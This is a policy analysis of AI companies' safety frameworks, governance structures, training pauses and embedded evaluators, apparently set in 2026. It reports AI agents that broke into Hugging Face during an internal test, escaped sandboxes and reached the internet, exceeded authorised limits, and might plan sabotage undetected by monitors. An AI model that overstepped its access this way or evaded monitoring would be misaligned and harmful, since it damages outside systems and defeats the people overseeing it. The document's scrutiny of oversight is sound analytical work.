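Other companies' frameworks also make safeguards depend on what competitors do. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

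Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a model reached the Critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only matched those already released by others might not qualify.

Anthropic's current policy specifies when its competitors' behaviour obliges it to do more on safety. The two strongest promises apply only to models past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument about their own, it will delay development until its precautions are at least as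 good as theirs.

Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, or where it cannot tell whether that is the case. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Companies are under the most pressure to cut corners in these conditions. However, if a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the policy requires both the board and the Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report.

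The argument for such clauses is that if a terrorist can get the same help from an unguarded model elsewhere, one company's refusal protects few people, and the customers it loses may move to a less careful supplier. This argument is reasonable for misuse but weak for misalignment. An accident at another laboratory would not have made OpenAI's agents any less likely to break into Hugging Face. Each developer that cannot control its models adds a separate risk, so a rival's carelessness does not justify accepting more risk.

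The clauses also weaken each other. Suppose three developers each promise strong safeguards unless a rival releases a dangerous model without them. A single such release then frees the others from their promises, even if it comes from a company with no framework, such as Mistral.

OpenAI did not cite its clause when it changed its practices that summer. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI later complained that it had to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

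### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical threshold

The hardest case so far under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* came in August 2026. The framework classes a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards while it is developing the model, whether or not it plans a release. It is supposed to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

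On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and required the strictest security for any work involving the model. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research. Jobs that already met the new requirements continued.

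OpenAI announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

Whether OpenAI complied with its framework depends on how one reads the instruction to halt. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had settled on a Critical standard. On a more generous reading, the August security requirements were that standard, and OpenAI could continue any work that met them. The generous reading is plausible, since the measures were substantial and OpenAI did stop work that fell short. But OpenAI wrote the standard after it had the model, and it judged for itself whether the safeguards were sufficient.

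Outsiders had little part in that decision. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each had a researcher inside OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. But they assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, so their findings do not cover the version OpenAI strengthened for Astra. Outside organisations could test the model, but under the framework none of them had a vote on its classification or release.

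Axios reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

### Can a company be bound by a rule it can rewrite?

The companies argue that frameworks have to change because the science is young. The July break-in is good evidence for this. OpenAI's framework had a general requirement for safeguards during development, but it applied only to Critical models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, weeks before OpenAI suspected that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every test in which models used tools. Keeping the old rules would have left that gap open.

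The case against letting companies amend their own safety frameworks rests mostly on when they have made changes. In May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model. Anthropic removed its entry-level research threshold two weeks after it had struggled to rule out that a model had reached it. OpenAI began rewriting its framework when a model had possibly reached the highest level.

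Each of these changes may have been correct. Anthropic said that the weapons risk at that level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected it. OpenAI's changes in August made its practices stricter. Companies also learn most about a rule when they first have to apply it, which partly explains the timing. But outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from an evasion when the company holds the evidence and has a financial interest in the answer.

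Rules need frequent revision for scientific reasons, but it does not follow that the company subject to them should control the revision. Tax law changes almost every year and still binds taxpayers, because they cannot change it themselves. A company could likewise revise its safety framework often but be required to get an outsider's approval, to give a few months' notice, or to apply any weaker rule only to models it had not yet begun training.

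The best objection to outside approval is that most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, and a slow approving body might preserve tests that no longer measure anything useful. Similarly, Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing its Risk Reports. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organisations would help create them. Anthropic concedes the principle of outside approval in its policy, which says that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is adequate.

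### The pauses of 2026

Companies paused some of their most valuable work in 2026. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. This stage can be risky because the model may use tools while developers are still shaping its behaviour.

| Company and date | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
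| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold on 18 November |

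The pauses were costly. OpenAI wrote in August that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It gave no figure for lost revenue, so the full cost is unknown.

The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet during training. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was much better than in the spring, when OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks. OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before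 the break-in occurred in the records. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI had built the system with that attack in mind.

Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents attack the research environment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its systems for shutting down a run. It concluded that the tests had revealed no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out a more difficult route.

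OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on the main condition that they train without live internet access. OpenAI set that condition itself and decided when it had met it. It published the details in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. By then, METR and Redwood had reported the flaws they found in the summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. By 23 October, OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

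OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to check, because anyone can see that the model is not on sale. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed it as an example of a model held back for safety. OpenAI gave up a product but did not end the series, since Gray Swan's tracker already includes results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

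Anthropic's pause of its higher-risk training environments is harder to assess, because outsiders know little beyond what the company announced. According to InfoCom, Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

These events count against the view that companies will never accept a loss for safety. They are weaker evidence that commitments are binding, because the pauses did not closely follow the promises. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but it later paused some training anyway. OpenAI had a rule about halting for Critical models, but its September pause followed a containment failure, which its thresholds do not include. The pauses may also have been self-interested, since an agent that breaks into other people's systems exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations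 and angry customers. Stronger evidence would be a company pausing for a long time over a danger the public could not see, while a rival kept training.

### Safety cases for training runs

During the September pause, OpenAI published guidelines that might make such decisions routine. The guidelines call for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers would start with the conclusion that a training run is safe enough, then set out the evidence for each part of that conclusion. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, whereas with a threshold, work continues until a test detects danger.

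OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documents would give evidence of how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors its actions. For example, developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating and store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them. They would also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a threshold at which this would block the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model by staff or customers.

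OpenAI also proposed a new sign-off process in which several senior managers, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. IT之家 also reported that in November OpenAI disclosed a central control that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

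Individual vetoes are an improvement on a group that only advises. Leadership could overrule the Safety Advisory Group under the earlier procedure, but a single determined manager could stop a run under this one. Automatic pauses also help because they do not depend on anyone being willing to interrupt expensive work.

The proposal still falls short of the practice that inspired it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain barred offshore installations from operating until a government regulator had accepted their safety cases. In its November account, by contrast, OpenAI describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It says the Safety Advisory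 Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The managers who would hold the vetoes all work for OpenAI, and its chief executive can replace them.

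## Boards, charters and trusts inside the companies

A company's board can replace its chief executive, so a company can bind its managers by fixing in its charter who elects the directors and what the directors must consider. The charter is the founding document that a company files with a state. It is harder to change than a safety framework because amendments normally need the approval of both directors and shareholders.

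OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This status protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it does little to compel them to do so. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders, and not people harmed by a company's models, can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. In a private company, they need at least 2 per cent of the shares to sue. Courts also accept almost any balance struck by informed directors who have no personal conflict of interest. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did within about a year of starting as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023.

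OpenAI and Anthropic each let an organisation without investors choose most or all of their directors. At OpenAI this is a nonprofit foundation, and at Anthropic it is a trust.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board had full legal control of the business. That November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Ilya Sutskever, then a director, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board.

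OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the staff stay. If they had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with few employees and little value. A board's power to dismiss a chief executive is therefore weaker when employees can move together to a rival willing to hire them.

The episode is a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because the directors were not trying to stop one and gave the staff little explanation. Employees might accept a month's delay more readily than the loss of their chief executive, if the board explained why. But the board would still need their cooperation to carry out the delay.

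The crisis also led OpenAI to start changing its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

### The undertakings to California and Delaware

A nonprofit must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general check that it does. OpenAI therefore had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, where it has its headquarters, before it could restructure. It completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

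California and Delaware both obtained commitments in return for not objecting. California's are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with 28 clauses. Delaware issued a separate statement with largely the same commitments.

**Control (clauses 2 and 7).** The Foundation's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, though that power is not described as exclusive. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that can vote on directors. The Foundation keeps these powers however small its economic stake becomes, but its board can choose to give up the Class N shares.

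**What directors must consider (clause 8).** On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual rule for public benefit corporations, whose directors may trade safety against profit. The directors still have a lot of discretion, because one could approve a hasty release in the sincere belief that humanity benefits most if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals.

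**The Safety and Security Committee's powers (clauses 9 to 11).** The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. It can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's framework. A contract between the Foundation and the company must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, including model development processes. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as the company's directors.

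**Notice to the state (clauses 11 and 17 to 20).** The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum period for this. The attorney general can hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to review the transactions that need 21 days' notice. The company's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year.

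Under clauses 24 and 27, the San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes, and the agreement ends only if both OpenAI and the attorney general consent in writing.

The last of these clauses makes the undertakings more durable than anything in a safety framework, because OpenAI cannot withdraw from them on its own, however much the market changes. They are also more binding than a public promise, since a state official can take OpenAI to court over them.

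The agreement, however, sets no penalty for a breach. Its only parties are OpenAI and the attorney general, so a worried employee or a company that OpenAI's agents have attacked cannot enforce it as a party. The attorney general has a right to notice of a proposed change but no right to refuse it, and would have only a few weeks to negotiate or persuade a court to block it under charity law. Attorneys general in both states are elected, and a successor could enforce the terms less vigorously or agree to loosen them.

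### The committee's record

OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight body in 2024, before the restructuring, with Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. Altman had left the committee by then. According to The Decoder, its other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and Sony's former top lawyer, Nicole Seligman. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements with the states largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

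A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer in October 2025 that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, accepts this as evidence that the committee works to some extent.

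Kolter's testimony is the best available evidence that a body outside management has held up a frontier model. He gave it under oath, and it contradicts the claim that the committee only approves what managers have decided. But he described only delays, not a release that the committee blocked for good, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. A three-day delay to finish a report would be much weaker evidence of the committee's power than a three-month delay that lost OpenAI its lead over Google. The absence of pushback from managers could mean that they respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

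He also testified before OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August, so his testimony does not cover the committee's part in that decision or in the later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over its hacking abilities.

The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test of the committee's oversight. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the cyber test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. The campaign found no public information on whether anyone had told the committee about these events. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

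A power to halt releases could not have prevented this attack, because it happened during internal testing. The committee's approval right might have covered the tests, since it applies to how OpenAI develops models. That depends on how the contract defines "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published the contract.

The committee's powers, however wide, are of little use if its members do not know what is happening at the company. They are part-time directors, and in early September the campaign could find no evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation can get help under clause 13 of the California agreement, which requires the company to supply, free of charge, the staff and services the Foundation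 reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what those are, the Foundation's board decides.

The Foundation's board may hesitate to use its final say because nearly all its members are also directors of the company. In early September, Kolter was the only exception. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards that summer, run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. The undertakings required a second Foundation-only director within a year, which would address part of the problem. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same requirement.

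On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the committee. He helped develop the method of training models on human feedback while working at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on AI. According to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement about seven weeks before the deadline.

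In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion.

Christiano's appointment gives the committee a member who can question OpenAI's researchers on technical details and who has publicly committed himself to taking the danger seriously. He would find it hard to approve a reckless release quietly. But he is only one member, and the committee has published very little about its decisions. He wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and outsiders cannot yet judge the committee that way.

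### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust has places for five trustees, with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and none may have a financial stake in the company. It holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors it could elect grew in stages. When Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust formed a majority.

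The trust acts only through these directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and none of its described powers lets it stop a release. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous, they could advise the board and, if the board ignored them, replace a majority of its members. That threat is powerful, but carrying it out would be slow, and the model might be on sale before the new directors met.

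Anthropic's directors have more freedom than OpenAI's. Even on safety questions, Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit. Anthropic relies on who chooses its directors, whereas OpenAI also restricts what its directors may consider. Anthropic's advantage is that its trustees have no financial stake, while most directors of OpenAI's Foundation also sit on the board of the company it oversees.

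The main weakness of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is that others can change or end it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the trust's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes three ways to amend its terms. The trustees and shareholders could agree to a change. The trustees and directors could also agree to one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this last route "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees and said the required supermajority would grow over time.

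This failsafe is reasonable from an investor's point of view, since five people with no money at stake could otherwise ruin the company. But it means the trust can restrain shareholders only while enough of them tolerate it. According to a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's overall, despite the investors' power to terminate the trust.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have gained 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single Class F share, according to the prospectus the company published for investors before selling shares to the public in autumn 2026. The share belongs to the founders' company, Founder LLC, and carries about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 held by ordinary shareholders, so issuing more ordinary shares never dilutes it. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides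 how to use the share, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

The trust still elects most of the board, and the founders' votes decide the remaining seats. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the prospectus by AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees side with them. Employees have their own Class E shares, which carry votes only on special matters. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

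If he is right about the votes, the new structure protects the trust better from outside investors than from Anthropic's own leaders, which is a serious gap because the trust is meant to check those leaders. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023 and still forced the board to take Altman back. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, employees could help the founders win under the company's own rules.

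If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the founders' special share without payment. The trust keeps its right to appoint directors after that. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, making it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the directors quickly.

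Because the trust elects a majority of directors, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on its nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

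### Companies under their founders' control

Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable foundation or trust. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths of the votes at Meta the same way. SpaceX bought xAI in 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. SpaceX's stock market listing that year concentrated power with Elon Musk.

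Founders with this much power can resist investors who want faster growth, so a founder who cares about safety can be patient. But nobody inside the company can make the founder keep a promise. The kind of board safety committee that the White House Accord calls for would answer to directors whom the founder can vote out.

Meta shows how little other shareholders can do about safety at such a company. For years it resisted activists who raised child safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about child safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

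These companies differ less from Anthropic than they did before Anthropic's founders acquired their special share. The remaining differences are that at Anthropic seven people must decide together, and the trust rather than the founders elects most of the board.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Libnanews. OpenAI is reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner. A listed company must publish regular accounts and describe the main risks to its business, information that a private company can withhold.

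An AI company also faces lawsuits if it misleads investors. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the offering documents, even if the company did not intend to deceive them. For later statements, they have to show that the company lied or was reckless. A company that told investors it tested every model for dangerous capabilities, when it had skipped some tests, would risk a lawsuit as well as bad publicity.

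Such lawsuits protect investors, however, and the public only indirectly. Investors must show that they lost money because of the false statement, so they have no claim if a breach harms outsiders without hurting the share price. Courts also tend to dismiss claims about vague statements. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled shareholders by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. The court's reason was that the code was aspirational. Lawyers for a company about to go public therefore have a reason to replace a precise safety promise with a vague one.

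Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. On his reading, Anthropic commits to admitting outside evaluators but will slow frontier model development only if the rest of the industry does too.

The prospectus warns investors that Anthropic may delay or abandon opportunities to serve its public purpose, even if this lowers its share price. If Anthropic held back a model and its shares fell, investors would find it hard to argue that they hadn't been warned.

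A listing also makes it easier to sue over the public purpose itself. In a listed company, Delaware law requires the shareholders who bring such a case to hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. KSL reported that Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, 2 per cent would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply, and many pension funds could meet it. They could argue that directors had neglected either the public purpose or shareholders' financial interests, since directors have to weigh both.

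Pressure on Anthropic is more likely to come from its finances than from shareholder votes, because ordinary shareholders have only 49.9 per cent of the vote on general matters. Anthropic has agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, and it cannot cancel most of these contracts. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the 12 months to September 2026. Anthropic has large cash reserves, but during a long pause it would have to keep paying for computers while its income stalled. A falling share price would also make it harder to raise money and to keep employees whose pay includes shares.

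If OpenAI went public, the undertakings would still be in force. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. A critic told Fortune in June that the structure might lower the price investors would pay, and that he would not be surprised if OpenAI then asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement, though they would be free to refuse.

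## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Boards and trusts learn most of what they know about a company's models from its managers. An outside evaluator, an organisation that the developer does not own, can test the models or examine the company's safety practices for itself. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the company, with access to internal models, records and staff. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators. By mid-November both companies had agreed terms with some evaluators, but OpenAI's terms were much narrower than its chief executive had promised.

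### From pledge to contract

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the process that produced them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. In the post announcing the essay, Amodei called the access "permanent, employee-level" (quoted in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down*, 2026).

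The same day, Altman called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. He gave no date, number of evaluators or length of stay, but "the same" can only refer to what Amodei had just proposed. An outsider could therefore check at least whether the evaluators had continuous, employee-like access and whether they were examining OpenAI's compliance with its own rules.

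On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR had already investigated the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research specialises in studying whether models deceive their developers, and Transluce builds methods for examining AI systems. Goodfire, a start-up, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted many of the terms on his blog thezvi, noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

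| Evaluator | Question | Length and team | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Four months, six people | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved researchers | Two reports, with redactions at OpenAI's request |
| METR | Did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in ways that its tests and monitors missed? | First phase covers that run only | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
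| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, approved researchers | Findings, but no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? | Interpretability researchers inside OpenAI | Internal models and systems | Findings as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

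This access is valuable because Apollo and METR will see training records. Testers who can only send questions to a finished model cannot see what its training rewarded. METR can also set its own priorities within the run it is studying.

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that demanding tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because if a model could plan sabotage without leaving a trace, an absence of recorded attempts would prove little. OpenAI intends this work to complement its safety cases, which so far only its own staff would have judged.

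### Interviews, attestations and redactions

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

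Apollo also cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it by other means. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team turned off a monitor for a weekend to speed up a training run. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

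The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be wrong and a published rumour is hard to correct. But OpenAI learns from a request for attestation that somebody has talked, and may easily guess who, because the list of approved interviewees is short. That could discourage the staff with the most to report from speaking, especially since OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers over how they shared information with outside collaborators.

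The rules on redaction are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. But OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo will find it harder to describe the effect of records it never saw than the effect of redactions to its own text.

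None of the four organisations can read OpenAI employees' internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to speak to employees. She asked people to imagine being an "employee" who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

This restriction is serious because formal records often leave out the reasons for a decision. An evaluator who could read the staff's messages might have questioned the staff's advice in late June that the cyber test behind the Hugging Face attack did not need to stop.

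### Does OpenAI's programme meet the pledge?

In October, METR had published a more ambitious plan for an alignment assessment, in which it would check a developer's agents broadly for misalignment and try to establish the worst outcomes they could plausibly cause. Ideally, its researchers would have the same access as an employee studying similar questions, including access to the training code. Mowshowitz writes that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI instead gave METR one training run to examine, and conceded in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

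The main criticism is that OpenAI has brought in outside experts to work on particular research questions, not to check on the company. None of the four engagements is meant to find out whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the first job on Amodei's list and, in Mowshowitz's view, the primary function of an embedded evaluator. Mowshowitz also objects that the engagements are short pilots. He quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, who called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step towards better ones.

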